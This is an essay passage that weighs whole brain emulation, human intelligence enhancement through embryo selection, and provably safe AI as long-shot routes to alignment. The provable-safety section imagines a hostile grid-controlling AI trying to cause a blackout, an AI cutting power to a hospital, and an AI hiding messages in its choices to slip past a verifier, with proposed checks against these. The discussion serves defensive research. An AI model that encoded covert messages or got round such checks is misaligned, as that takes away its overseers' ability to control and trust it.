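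Suppose someone scans the brain of an alignment researcher of great ability and good character. A company could then run hundreds of copies of her, perhaps faster than she thought in life. It could pause them, restore them from backups and give several the same problem to see whether they agreed. The copies could work on alignment or monitor other AI systems. A more ambitious plan is to improve the copies gradually until they are superhuman, checking at each stage that their values are intact.

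Whole brain emulation appeals to pessimists because it avoids the step they distrust most, shaping an AI's drives through training. An accurate copy would have the drives of a person whom others had known for decades.

Foresight Institute attached three conditions. Powerful AI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation a great deal, and the faster work must not create new dangers, for instance by producing more insights for AI development than for safety.

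### Scanning a brain

The scan destroys the brain, so it has to be done after death. Technicians treat the tissue with chemicals that preserve its structure. In the older method, they then cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. A typical human brain is 93 millimetres tall and would yield about three million slices at 30 nanometres each.

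At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or roughly a seventh of all the digital storage in the world in 2025. Existing compression methods can shrink such images up to 128 times without spoiling the later steps, so the microscopes are a bigger problem than storage. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 electron microscopes would need about ten years to scan one human brain. At $3 million each, the microscopes alone would cost $90 billion. That estimate, which amounts to 300,000 microscope-years, may be too low. The same researchers expect a mouse brain to occupy 40 to 50 advanced microscopes for five years, and scaling that up by volume gives more than half a million microscope-years for a human brain.

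Electron microscopes also show a neuron's shape much better than its chemistry. They show where two neurons meet but reveal little about which receptor proteins are there, and those proteins affect how strongly one neuron influences the other.

The newer method, expansion microscopy, soaks the tissue in a gel that swells, moving fine details far enough apart for an ordinary light microscope to see them. Fluorescent labels can also mark particular proteins. One version, LICONN, expands tissue about 16-fold in each direction, so a 1.2-litre brain would become about 4,900 litres of gel. The LICONN team imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in six and a half hours. At that rate, one microscope running continuously would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year and need roughly 900,000 years for a human brain.

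Another system, ExA-SPIM, records images about 56 times as fast, though too coarsely to trace every connection. Nobody has built a microscope that combines its speed with LICONN's detail, but if better optics made that possible, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years. At ExA-SPIM's prices of $175,000 to $250,000 per microscope, enough microscopes to finish in a year would cost between $2.8 billion and $4 billion, before staff, chemicals and any repeat rounds of labelling.

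Robert McIntyre, of the brain preservation company Nectome, was far more hopeful at the 2023 workshop. He thought a human scan could take under a year and cost less than $100 million. That budget would allow about $6,000 for each of 16,000 microscopes, so he would need a much faster method than this one.

Software must next follow each neuron from image to image and identify its connections. It sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people have to correct these mistakes. In a reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of human cortex published in 2024, corrections took more than three and a half hours per neuron. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a brain would take 300 billion hours. A program called PATHFINDER has since made correction 84 times faster on high-quality mouse images. Even with the same gain on a human brain, the job would take nearly two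 million people a full year. But AI is most likely to take over this step, of all the steps, and progress has been quick. The cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

### Making the copy run

To run a copy of a brain, researchers need its wiring diagram. They also need rules for how each neuron responds to signals and changes with experience, because the diagram doesn't show this.

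They understand the first kind of rule fairly well. A typical neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires a brief electrical pulse when its voltage passes a threshold. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for how sodium and potassium currents produce that pulse, and modellers still use them. Simpler models track only the voltage and the threshold. It isn't clear how much detail a faithful copy would need, but researchers can test a model by comparing its pulses with those of real neurons. A scan can also supply some of the missing numbers. In one part of the mouse cortex, for example, the size of a synapse (the junction between two neurons) is a good guide to its strength.

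Learning is much harder to model. The brain stores lasting memories largely by strengthening, weakening, adding and removing synapses. Under one well-known rule, a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. The simple form of this rule fails when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates. Changes in real synapses can take hours or days and depend on long chains of chemical reactions that are hard to observe in living tissue.

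A more detailed scan would not solve this, because it could show how strong a synapse was at death but not how another hour of conversation would have changed it. Researchers could study these changes by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them in different ways, and preserving and examining them at different times. Nobody knows whether they would need closer to a million measurements, which would cost $100 million at $100 each, or a hundred million, which would cost $10 billion.

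Builders could leave out learning and keep every connection as it was in the scan. The copy could still recognise a friend or answer a question, because its wiring would contain the old memories. But it would hold anything new only in the current activity of its neurons or in brief changes to its synapses, which fade within seconds. It might forget the start of a proof before reaching the end. Zanichelli and colleagues leave long-term learning out of both scenarios they use to estimate computing needs, and say these emulations could not form new memories.

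A frozen copy could write itself notes, as people with severe amnesia do, and it would at least not drift from the original. But alignment research means learning ideas that nobody had when the brain was scanned, and notes would be a poor substitute for that learning. McIntyre suggested that a type of AI model with an unlimited working memory might capture the missing changes. He also distinguished memories from before an upload from those formed after it, so the two might be stored differently. This would give the copy a learning system that the original person never had, though.

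Renaud Jolivet, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University, complained at the workshop that earlier speakers had overlooked glial cells, which surround neurons and may take part in computation. Hormones and slow-acting signalling molecules may also matter.

### Worms, flies and mice

The best test of this is whether researchers can emulate a small animal. The table shows the state of that work in late 2025, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe it.

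| Brain | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Whole nervous system | 136 neurons steering a simulated body |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain | 127,400 neurons with simplified rules |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth | Full number of neurons, with estimated wiring |

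Researchers have not yet fully simulated even the worm C. elegans, which ought to be an easy case. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, and a volunteer project called OpenWorm has been trying to simulate the animal since 2011. The best recent model, BAAIWorm, can zigzag towards a chemical as a real worm does, but it includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces little of its other behaviour.

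One reason for the slow progress is that the wiring is a poor guide to the worm's activity. Researchers used light to switch on neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled in ways the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. If a scan of 300 neurons can miss something that important, a scan of a human brain could too, and the person would be dead before anyone found the omission.

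Results from the fly are more encouraging. Philip Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 report, and his colleagues built a model from the fly's wiring and a crude guess at whether each neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours. They adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses. The model got 91% of 164 predictions right, mostly about the circuits for feeding and for grooming the antennae. However, its neurons do not fire until stimulated, and it ignores most chemical signalling. The model shows that wiring can explain a good deal about particular reflexes in a fly, but it is far from reproducing the whole animal.

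Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain at the level of synapses. The largest sample mapped in that detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had checked about 1,700 of its axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the brain. With microscopes, researchers can see individual cells only in the outer millimetre or so of a living mouse's brain, so they will have to work out what the deeper neurons do from their structure. They plan to learn how in worms, fish and flies first, where they can measure both structure and activity.

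Some teams have simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains. The largest such model was a test of computers, not a copy of anyone's mind. It had 86 billion simplified neurons, with connections estimated from medical scans that can't distinguish individual cells. It ran on about 14,000 graphics chips and took one to two hours to simulate a minute of activity.

### The price of an hour's thought

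Running an accurate copy would be expensive, mainly because the computer has to store data on every synapse. Suppose there are 170 trillion synapses and each needs 20 bytes. The copy would then need 3.4 petabytes, which would fill the memory of about 42,500 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, it would cost $85,000 an hour to run. If the builders could safely drop the weakest half of the synapses, the copy would need about 21,000 chips and cost a little over $40,000 an hour.

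These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and at the upper end the cost would be about six times higher. It would rise further if neurons needed more detailed models, or fall if newer chips made memory cheaper.

The copy probably would not think much faster than a person either. Simulations typically update every neuron 10,000 times for each second of brain time. A copy running at 100 times human speed would have a millionth of a second for each update, about as long as it takes to send a message from one machine to another. A copy may be able to run at a few times human speed, but it could not do centuries of research in months, at least on today's kind of hardware.

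If each copy of a human mind needed 20,000 H100 chips, a million chips could run about 50 copies. The chips would cost about $17.5 billion a year, and ordinary researchers would work the same number of hours for a tiny fraction of that. The chips needed for one copy could instead run more than a thousand AI systems, even if each system used 16 chips.

Emulation therefore makes little sense as a cheap source of research. Its supporters would have to argue that the copies are worth the price because nobody else is capable and trustworthy enough. A government that believed this could afford 50 copies of an exceptional scientist. But, as with CoEms, 50 more human-level researchers at roughly human speed might not be enough to solve alignment.

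### Trusting an emulated person

The argument for trusting a copy assumes that it stays like the original, but small errors in its learning rules could change it. Sleep loss and common drugs can change how people remember, feel and make decisions without making them incoherent. A copy with slightly wrong rules might likewise pass an hour's interview but be a different person after a year of work. Testing for this would take a year at real-time speed and, at $40,000 an hour, cost $350 million.

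People also disagree about how much of a person lies outside the brain. Hormones and other body chemistry constantly affect mood and drives, so an emulation might need a simulated body that matches the original. Others reply that people lose limbs or receive new organs without becoming someone else, which suggests that a rough substitute would be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues describe both views and hope experiments will settle the question.

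Because the scan destroys the brain, nobody could compare the copy with the living original, but friends could question it, and researchers could check its answers against tests the person took before dying. Finding a suitable volunteer would also be difficult, because most people who agreed would presumably be close to death, and few would be leading alignment researchers of outstanding character.

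Even a perfect copy would be only as trustworthy as the person copied, and she would face circumstances that no person has faced. She would wake up as software, with dozens of duplicates, and other people could pause or delete her. If her job were to control dangerous AI, she might also have great power, and many people who behaved well in ordinary life have behaved badly when given less power than that. Making her more intelligent would add to the uncertainty, since it would alter her brain far more than any drug does, and nobody knows which of her values would survive.

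Some sceptics conclude that an emulation would be no safer than a well-tested AI. Developers can run an AI model through millions of tests, study its internal workings and retrain it if they dislike the results. They could test an emulated person in many of the same ways, but her neurons would be at least as hard to interpret, and retraining her would defeat the purpose of copying a human mind.

Pessimism about AI alignment strengthens one argument for emulation, which is that a copied human mind would have familiar faults. Someone who is 95% sure that ordinary training will fail may reasonably prefer such a mind to one whose drives nobody understands, but only if the copy is accurate enough to have those faults and no new ones. People who believe that ordinary training mostly works have little reason to prefer an emulated human, which would be expensive and might be damaged.

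### Too late without a halt

Supporters have a harder time answering the objection about timing. Maximilian Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, has guessed elsewhere that the first convincing mouse emulation might come in the 2030s and cost about a billion dollars, and the first human one by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions. He called these figures optimistic and said the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. Few people who fear superintelligence expect it to take that long to arrive if AI development continues at its present pace.

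Advanced AI could speed up the work, especially tracing neurons and designing experiments, but it could not remove the physical steps. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature, tissue takes weeks to prepare, and a sensible team would emulate at least one mouse before scanning a person. Even with superhuman help and unlimited money, the whole process would probably take more than a year, and by then it would already be settled whether the AI that made it possible was under control.

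More money would help, but not quickly, because fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation and new researchers need years of training in delicate laboratory work. At the 2023 workshop, Foresight Institute awarded development grants of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. The second prize went to a plan to emulate the simplest possible set of neurons and check that a memory had survived, which is the kind of evidence the field lacks. Such projects could use far more money now. Even then, a human emulation within five years would be very unlikely.

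The best reply is that a long halt in AI development would give emulation the time it needs. A treaty with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. If better funding cut the time emulation needs from 20 years to 12, the chance of the treaty lasting long enough would rise to 54%. With a 10% yearly risk of collapse, the same funding would raise the chance from 12% to 28%. Funding and a halt are therefore worth more together than separately, provided the money saves years.

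A halt might also make emulation harder. The treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose would put most high-performance AI chips under supervision, and a single emulated person might need 20,000 of them. Governments would have to allow a computing cluster large enough to train a powerful AI and make sure nobody used it to train one.

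## Human intelligence enhancement

Human intelligence amplification (HIA) would increase the number of exceptional people, rather than copy existing ones as emulation would. Most of its supporters favour reprogenetics, partly because parents can already choose among embryos by predicted intelligence. The gains so far are small, and a child conceived this year will need about twenty years before contributing to alignment.

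### A shortage of ideas

On this view, alignment research lacks ideas that money can't buy. Benson-Tilsen, who left alignment research to work on reprogenetics, compares the problem in his *FAQ* to the ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon in 15 years. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he writes that nobody knows how to align superhuman AI, how to stop its development for good, or how to persuade nearly everyone to leave it alone for a century. He attributes all three failures to a lack of the right ideas, which take brainpower to find.

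Benson-Tilsen also thinks extra intelligence would help careful people more than reckless ones. He thinks safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI, just as a pile of nuclear fuel that produces steady power is much harder to build than one that melts down. People who only want to make AI more powerful can learn from repeated failures, because those failures don't kill everyone. People trying to align superhuman AI get only one attempt, so they depend more on working things out beforehand. But he also believes that AI developers still lack some of the ideas they need, which weakens his argument because brilliant newcomers could supply those ideas too.

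The new geniuses could help without solving alignment. They might find a way to keep a ban in force, or solve enough of the world's other problems that fewer people wanted to gamble on superhuman AI. Benson-Tilsen has become so pessimistic about alignment that he isn't sure whether they would be more likely to help by solving it or by finding some alternative.

One objection is that about 8,000 people alive today are already one in a million on any given measure of ability. Nearly all of them work on something other than alignment, and recruiting a few hundred would be much quicker than raising new ones. Benson-Tilsen replies partly that wisdom, persistence and philosophical insight are probably harder to amplify than intelligence, so they may have to occur by chance. If one genius in 100 has enough of these traits, 8,000 geniuses include 80 suitable people, and ten times as many would include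 800.

Some readers doubted that the main shortage is of ideas. One told TsviBT that the world may have more trouble carrying out the ideas it already has, in which case average intelligence matters more. Another claimed that reducing children's exposure to lead raises IQ for less than a dollar a point. TsviBT called that a fantastic investment if true, but said it would do little to increase the number of people at the very top of the intelligence range.

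### Choosing among embryos

Thousands of small differences in DNA each have a slight effect on a trait. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) gives the example of height, where one copy of a height-increasing variant adds between 0.1 and 1 millimetre, and a person can have two copies. Researchers estimate these effects from large studies and add them to get a polygenic score. A couple having IVF can ask a company to score their embryos, then have the highest-scoring one implanted.

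Psychologists scale IQ so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. Let r be the correlation between the score and intelligence, measured so that it reflects real differences between siblings. Compared with picking an embryo at random, the expected gain from picking the best of n is

gain = 15 × r × 0.71 × k(n).

The factor of 0.71 is the square root of a half, included because one couple's embryos have about half as much genetic variance as unrelated people. The last term, k(n), is how far the highest of n draws from a bell curve typically lies above the average. It is about 1.16 standard deviations for five draws and 1.54 for ten.

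Herasight, a company that sells these predictions, reports an r of about 0.45 from tests on pairs of siblings, after correcting for the unreliability of short intelligence tests. It keeps how it builds the score secret, so outsiders can't fully check the figure. Porneso says such scores explain only about 10% of the variation in a trait on average, which corresponds to an r of about 0.32. The table gives the expected gain in IQ points for both values.

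| Embryos to choose from | r = 0.45 | r = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 12.0 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 15.5 | 10.9 |

Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* puts the benefit of Herasight's predictor at 6 to 9 points, which by this formula would take between six and about twenty embryos, more than many couples have. Porneso thinks the method needs at least five embryos and is poorly suited to infertile couples. The best embryo may also fail to implant, and the second best of ten would give a gain of only about 4.8 points at the higher value of r.

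Advertising can make the gains look larger. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus, a rival of Herasight, projects a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the gain over an average embryo is about 7 points. In September 2026 the American advertising watchdog found that Nucleus had overstated the accuracy of its predictions, including for IQ, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Nucleus said it would appeal.

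The scores are also less accurate for people with little European ancestry, because most of the underlying studies used European populations. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said that current evidence did not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of screening embryos this way. Parents can still buy polygenic embryo selection. Martschenko and Trejo (2026) name four companies that offer it, though not all of them predict intelligence. Benson-Tilsen believes that many countries ban this kind of screening.

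Even a gain of 7 IQ points would do little for alignment. If every couple chose the best of ten embryos, about five in every million births would reach the level of intelligence that one in a million reaches today. Anyone who backs reprogenetics as an answer to AI is relying on much stronger methods that do not exist yet.

### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

Most of those methods depend on in vitro gametogenesis, which means making eggs or sperm in a laboratory from ordinary body cells. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi and his colleagues turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, which produced healthy pups that had healthy pups of their own.

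Human cells are harder to work with. Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) describes how the company turns blood cells into stem cells, then steers some towards becoming eggs and others towards becoming the cells that support eggs in an ovary. Together these cells form tiny balls of tissue that organise themselves much as a developing ovary does. The future eggs inside begin meiosis, the division that leaves an egg with one set of chromosomes instead of two. Conception announced in June 2026 that it had produced early human eggs this way, but it has not yet grown them to maturity.

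Lab-grown sperm is at a similar stage. EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* reports that a University of Pennsylvania team combined reprogrammed human cells with supporting cells from mouse testes and transplanted them into live mice. Some of the human cells began meiosis, but none matured fully. Delange (2026), in *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis*, warns that companies are moving faster than the science supports.

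A couple who could make eggs from a blood sample might choose among 100 or 1,000 embryos instead of ten. The table shows this would add only another 5 to 8 points, because each further embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far.

The technique matters more as a way to make heavily selected or edited cells safe to use. A cell carries chemical marks that control which genes are active, and the body resets many of them when it makes eggs and sperm. Cloning skips this process. Benson-Tilsen says pet cloners, especially in the early days, might make hundreds of embryos to get one or a few healthy animals. Doing that with children would be indefensible, so a laboratory would need a reliable way to set the marks correctly.

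### Selecting more than once

With such a method, a laboratory could select repeatedly before anyone was born. In iterated meiotic selection, it would put stem cells through meiosis, choose the resulting cells with the best scores, combine them in pairs to make new stem cells, and repeat the process. Each round would resemble a generation of selective breeding. In iterated editing, the laboratory would change a few genes at a time and check the cells after each change.

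Chromosome selection would work faster. People have 23 pairs of chromosomes and pass on one from each pair, usually a mixture of the two. If all the chromosomes contribute equally to the score, the two members of a pair differ by about 0.17 standard deviations on average, so taking the higher-scoring one gains about 0.083 over a random choice. A laboratory that could do this for every pair in both parents would make 46 such choices, for a total gain of 3.8 standard deviations. If the score's correlation with IQ (r) is 0.45, each standard deviation is worth 6.75 IQ points, for a total of about 26. A couple would need roughly 20 million embryos to do as well by ordinary selection.

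Benson-Tilsen wants parents to be able to have a child with an expected IQ of about 175. That would take a gain of 11 standard deviations on the same genetic score, and nobody alive is close to that far above average. The prediction therefore depends on small genetic effects continuing to add up far outside the range in which anyone has observed them. He points out that the effects show no visible sign of levelling off up to an IQ of about 130, but he is still investigating higher levels. One critic replied that genetic theories can't be trusted beyond what has been observed, the way physics can be trusted to send a rocket somewhere new, and that harmful side effects could take decades to appear.

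That is the most serious technical doubt about the plan, though the plan could still work if it missed its target. With half the hoped-for gain, the children's IQs would average about 137. Assuming they varied as much as other people, about one in 80 would still reach the level that one person in a million reaches today. With the full gain, they would average 175, and about 60% would reach that level. Increasing the number of such people in the world tenfold would therefore take about 120,000 children with the full gain, or 6 million with half of it.

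Some readers worried that genes for intelligence would also raise the risk of mental illness. Benson-Tilsen told one of them that the main known link is a small positive correlation with autism (about 0.2), and that other psychiatric conditions tend to be less common among people with high IQs. Parents could also select against a high risk of autism. But selecting for several goals at once would somewhat reduce the gain in intelligence, and nobody has tested selection this strong for either trait.

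The law is another obstacle. A reader of the FAQ wrote that most countries prohibit genetic modification that children would inherit, and that professional societies want a ten-year moratorium. Benson-Tilsen replied that such bans are mainly about gene editing, because today's editing tools are unsafe, and may not cover the selection methods he prefers. He conceded that governments could extend the bans. By his rough estimate, the public is split 45 to 55 on using reprogenetics to prevent disease, and 30 to 70 on using it to raise intelligence.

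### What ten years would be worth

The usual objection is that superhuman AI will arrive while the children are still at school, or even before they are born. Benson-Tilsen thinks 15 to 20 years might be long enough for some of them to start contributing, since the mathematician John von Neumann was doing important work at about 20. One critic estimated 20 to 25 years. Neither estimate includes the time needed to develop the technology.

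Benson-Tilsen's first defence is that nobody should be more than 80% sure that superhuman AI will arrive within 15 years. He thinks today's models owe most of their abilities to copying what humans have written, so their rapid progress doesn't show that developers have all the ideas they need. A reader responded with a long list of advances since 2023 and pointed out that models now discover new theorems. Benson-Tilsen answered that he had never expressed much doubt about theorem proving. That may be true, but he would be more convincing if he said what achievement short of superhuman AI would change his mind.

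His second argument assumes that the pessimists could be right about timing. Suppose superhuman AI has a fixed chance h of arriving each year, that its arrival kills everyone, and that HIA makes the world safe in year T if nothing has gone wrong by then. The chance of lasting that long is

S = (1 − h)^T.

With a 5% yearly chance, superhuman AI is more likely than not to arrive within 14 years. Yet if more work on HIA could make the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50, the chance of survival would rise by

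0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ = 12.9% − 7.7% = 5.2 percentage points.

If superhuman AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, it will probably arrive within seven years. Shortening an enhancement programme from 50 years to 40 would then raise its chance of finishing before superhuman AI arrives by 0.9⁴⁰ − 0.9⁵⁰, or just under one percentage point.

These numbers are surprisingly large for a project that would probably finish too late, but they hold only if HIA is certain to work once it arrives. Smarter people might fail to solve alignment, or most of them might prefer to study something else. Benson-Tilsen says society should not treat children as instruments for reducing AI risk, so nobody could count on recruiting them. If HIA had a 10% chance of success, both numbers would fall by 90%.

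The calculation also assumes that extra effort brings the date forward by a decade. The table shows how many percentage points a speed-up adds to the chance of survival under less generous assumptions.

| Effect of the extra work | 5% yearly chance of superhuman AI | 10% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Year 50 to year 40, certain to work | 5.2 | 0.96 |
| Year 50 to year 40, 10% chance of working | 0.52 | 0.096 |
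| Year 50 to year 49, certain to work | 0.40 | 0.057 |
| Year 50 to year 49, 10% chance of working | 0.040 | 0.006 |

Assuming a constant yearly chance can overstate or understate the value of a speed-up. If the yearly chance is 20% for the next ten years and then falls to 5%, the certain ten-year speed-up is worth 0.9 points instead of 5.2. Now suppose the yearly chance is constant but equally likely to be 2% or 20%. Using the average of 11% would make the speed-up worth only about 0.65 points, while calculating the two cases separately makes it worth about 4.1, nearly all of it from the slower, 2% case. Benson-Tilsen's warning against overconfidence is therefore more important than the calculation itself, because even a modest probability of slow progress can provide most of the benefit.

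Pessimism about alignment also directly raises the value of HIA. Someone who gives humanity an 80% chance of surviving superhuman AI should cut every figure in the table by four fifths, because most of the people HIA might save would have survived anyway. Someone almost certain that alignment will fail would hardly change the figures.

One critic objected that the argument loses most of its force if superhuman AI comes soon. The formula supports this objection. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% a year, humanity has a 1.5% chance of reaching year 40, so a plan that finishes then can add at most 1.5 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival. At 20% a year, the limit is about a hundredth of a percentage point.

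Benson-Tilsen's best answer is that a halt in AI development would need to end in a lasting solution. If a treaty cut the yearly chance of catastrophe to 2%, moving the arrival of human intelligence amplification (HIA) from year 50 to year 40 would raise the chance of reaching it safely by 8.2 percentage points, or by an expected 0.8 points if the effort had a 10% chance of success. He adds that if HIA is the only lasting way out, getting it a year sooner is worth as much as extending a pause by a year, because both remove one year of danger. In practice a longer pause is probably worth more, since it would also give every other programme an extra year.

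HIA might make a halt to AI development easier. If millions of brilliant people could cure diseases and create abundance, companies would have less reason to gamble on AI for the same benefits. Benson-Tilsen presumes this effect is not very large. A sceptical reader thought people build advanced AI because they think they can and because they expect it to be cheaper and quicker than raising geniuses. In this reader's view, having more geniuses would hardly deter them.

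### Whether adults would be quicker

Enhancing adults would avoid the twenty-year wait for enhanced embryos to mature. Researchers might edit genes in adult brain cells, transplant new cells, implant electrodes that connect the brain to computers, or develop drugs that make the brain's connections easier to change. Unlike embryos, adults could also consent to the risks. According to one commenter, Yudkowsky has suggested gene therapy for adult volunteers because babies would take too long to grow up.

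Benson-Tilsen agrees that a faster method would be better, and says he would probably drop reprogenetics to join a programme to enhance adults' intelligence if it were on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without one, he doubts that adult methods would be faster. Researchers can learn which genes affect intelligence by studying people who already exist, but they have no such data on brain implants or experimental drugs. They would have to try something, perhaps wait a year, and get one result. Animal tests could help check safety but wouldn't show whether a treatment makes humans better at original thought.

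The adult brain is also hard to modify. It is much less flexible than a child's, and the skull and the blood-brain barrier keep out most things researchers would like to put in. A developing brain may be able to compensate for a small genetic change, but an adult brain has less chance to adjust. Increasing the number of electrodes in an implant tenfold might take several years, and a useful device might need several such increases. Benson-Tilsen thinks the whole effort could easily take decades, though he admits he could be wrong.

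His argument shows that adult methods are uncertain, but a method that is less likely to work can still be the better choice if it might be ready sooner. Suppose an adult method has a 10% chance of working and would be ready in 15 years, while reprogenetics has a 50% chance and would produce working scientists in 30. If the chance of superhuman AI arriving is 5% each year, the adult method has a 4.6% chance of succeeding before then, and reprogenetics has a 10.7% chance. If the yearly chance is 10%, both have about a 2.1% chance. On these figures, anyone who thinks the yearly chance is higher than 10% should prefer the adult method.

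### The third person in the field

Benson-Tilsen also argues that HIA is badly neglected. He asks whether people would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation, or the third working to speed up HIA. He would put the next dollar into HIA or a global ban on advanced AI research before alignment research. One reader who expects superhuman AI sooner than Benson-Tilsen does found the argument basically correct and thought more people should work on HIA now.

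The comparison leaves out most of the people doing relevant work. Fertility companies, stem-cell laboratories and geneticists are already developing nearly everything reprogenetics needs, because the same technology could prevent disease and help people have children. Benson-Tilsen presents this as an advantage over methods for enhancing adults, which have no comparable market. But much of the progress will therefore happen without his readers' money, so donors can take credit only for making it happen sooner.

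He replies that important areas are still underfunded and that donors would still regret not having sped them up. That could well be true of chromosome selection, which is less useful to an ordinary fertility clinic than better eggs. A donor would need to know how many months a grant would be likely to save. On the least generous assumptions in the table, saving a whole year is worth between 0.006 and 0.04 percentage points.

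Others doubt that short AI timelines explain the neglect of reprogenetics research. One reader put their effect at about zero and blamed laws and social stigma, which long predate worries about ChatGPT. Benson-Tilsen said dozens of people had given him short timelines as a main reason for staying out of the field. Changing their minds would bring in some talent but would not make the technology legal or acceptable to parents.

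Another critic was willing to fund HIA as a "secondary strategy," a hedge against uncertainty about the long-term future. Benson-Tilsen accepted that it shouldn't become a top priority immediately and asked for more investigation first. He has been trying to set up an independent check of the polygenic scores that companies already sell, which would be a cheap first step.

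## Provable safety: guarantees by mathematical proof

Supporters of provable safety, the last of the four long shots, want an AI system to act only after a computer has checked a mathematical proof that the action is safe. This approach doesn't rely on better people or on an AI that reasons as humans do. Nobody would need to know the AI's goals, because a correct checker would reject a false proof even from a hostile system.

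### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general design. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, as well as Tegmark and Omohundro. The paper argues that testing can reveal faults but can't justify high confidence that none remain. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper proposes bridge-building as a model for AI. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% a decade.

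The proposed design has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs would affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof that an output meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or that its probability of violating the specification is below a stated limit. An output takes effect only after it passes this check.

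A proof can be extremely hard to find and still easy to check. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a checker for ordinary mathematics that is only 300 lines long. People can read and test a program that short, so they can let an AI they don't trust find the proof.

### A power-grid controller

Suppose an AI keeps a small electricity grid close to its proper frequency of 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency falls when people use more power than the generators supply, and rises when they use less. Every second, the AI can tell a large battery to push the frequency up or down by as much as 0.3 Hz. Let x be the grid's present distance from 50 Hz, u the battery's push and w the effect of everything else. The world model is

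next x = x + u + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1.

The specification is that x must stay between −0.5 and 0.5.

The verifier needs only to check that x + u is between −0.4 and 0.4 before accepting a push. Since w can add or subtract at most 0.1, the next x will be within the limits. A suitable push always exists, because even at the edge of the limits, moving the frequency 0.1 Hz back towards 50 is enough. A grid that starts within the limits therefore stays within them forever.

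If x is 0.3 and the AI requests a push of +0.2, the sum is 0.5, so the verifier rejects the request and a simple backup controller pushes the frequency back towards 50. The proof covers every possible AI, including one that is trying to cause a blackout, but not everything that could go wrong with the grid.

| Event | Does the proof rule it out? |
|---|---|
| The AI asks for a dangerous push | Yes |
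| A power station fails and the frequency drops 0.3 Hz in a second | No, the world model allows a drop of only 0.1 Hz |
| The battery runs flat | No, the world model ignores its charge |
| The frequency meter gives a false reading | No, the world model assumes it is accurate |
| Engineers give the AI control of the switches, and it steadies the grid by cutting off a hospital | No, the specification mentions only frequency |

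Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for an unreliable world model. If the chance that it is wrong is at most ε in any one step, a proved specification will hold for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million per second, the grid is at least 91% likely to stay within its limits for a day, but the formula guarantees practically nothing over a year. To promise 99% for a year, the engineers would need good reason to think the model fails at most about once a century.

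For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what actually happens. If disturbances of 0.09 Hz become common, the monitor can hand the grid to the backup controller before one exceeds 0.1 Hz. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) adds that the AI's actions then need only short-term guarantees. Each action has to leave the grid in a state from which the backup can recover.

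Ammann, another of the 17 authors, also considers an AI that hides messages in its choices. In most seconds the grid controller can choose among many safe pushes, and it could use those choices as a code. She would require a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one, such as the cheapest safe push. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information.

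### Chips that demand a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro's earlier proposal is much stronger. They want powerful chips to run only "proof-carrying code," software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Drones, DNA synthesis machines and chip factories would also require proofs.

They expect that most of the software would not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify. Networks would discover useful methods, and other tools would turn those methods into ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which a network learned to add, and a tool then turned it into a Python program. His team proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. He thinks general AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal.

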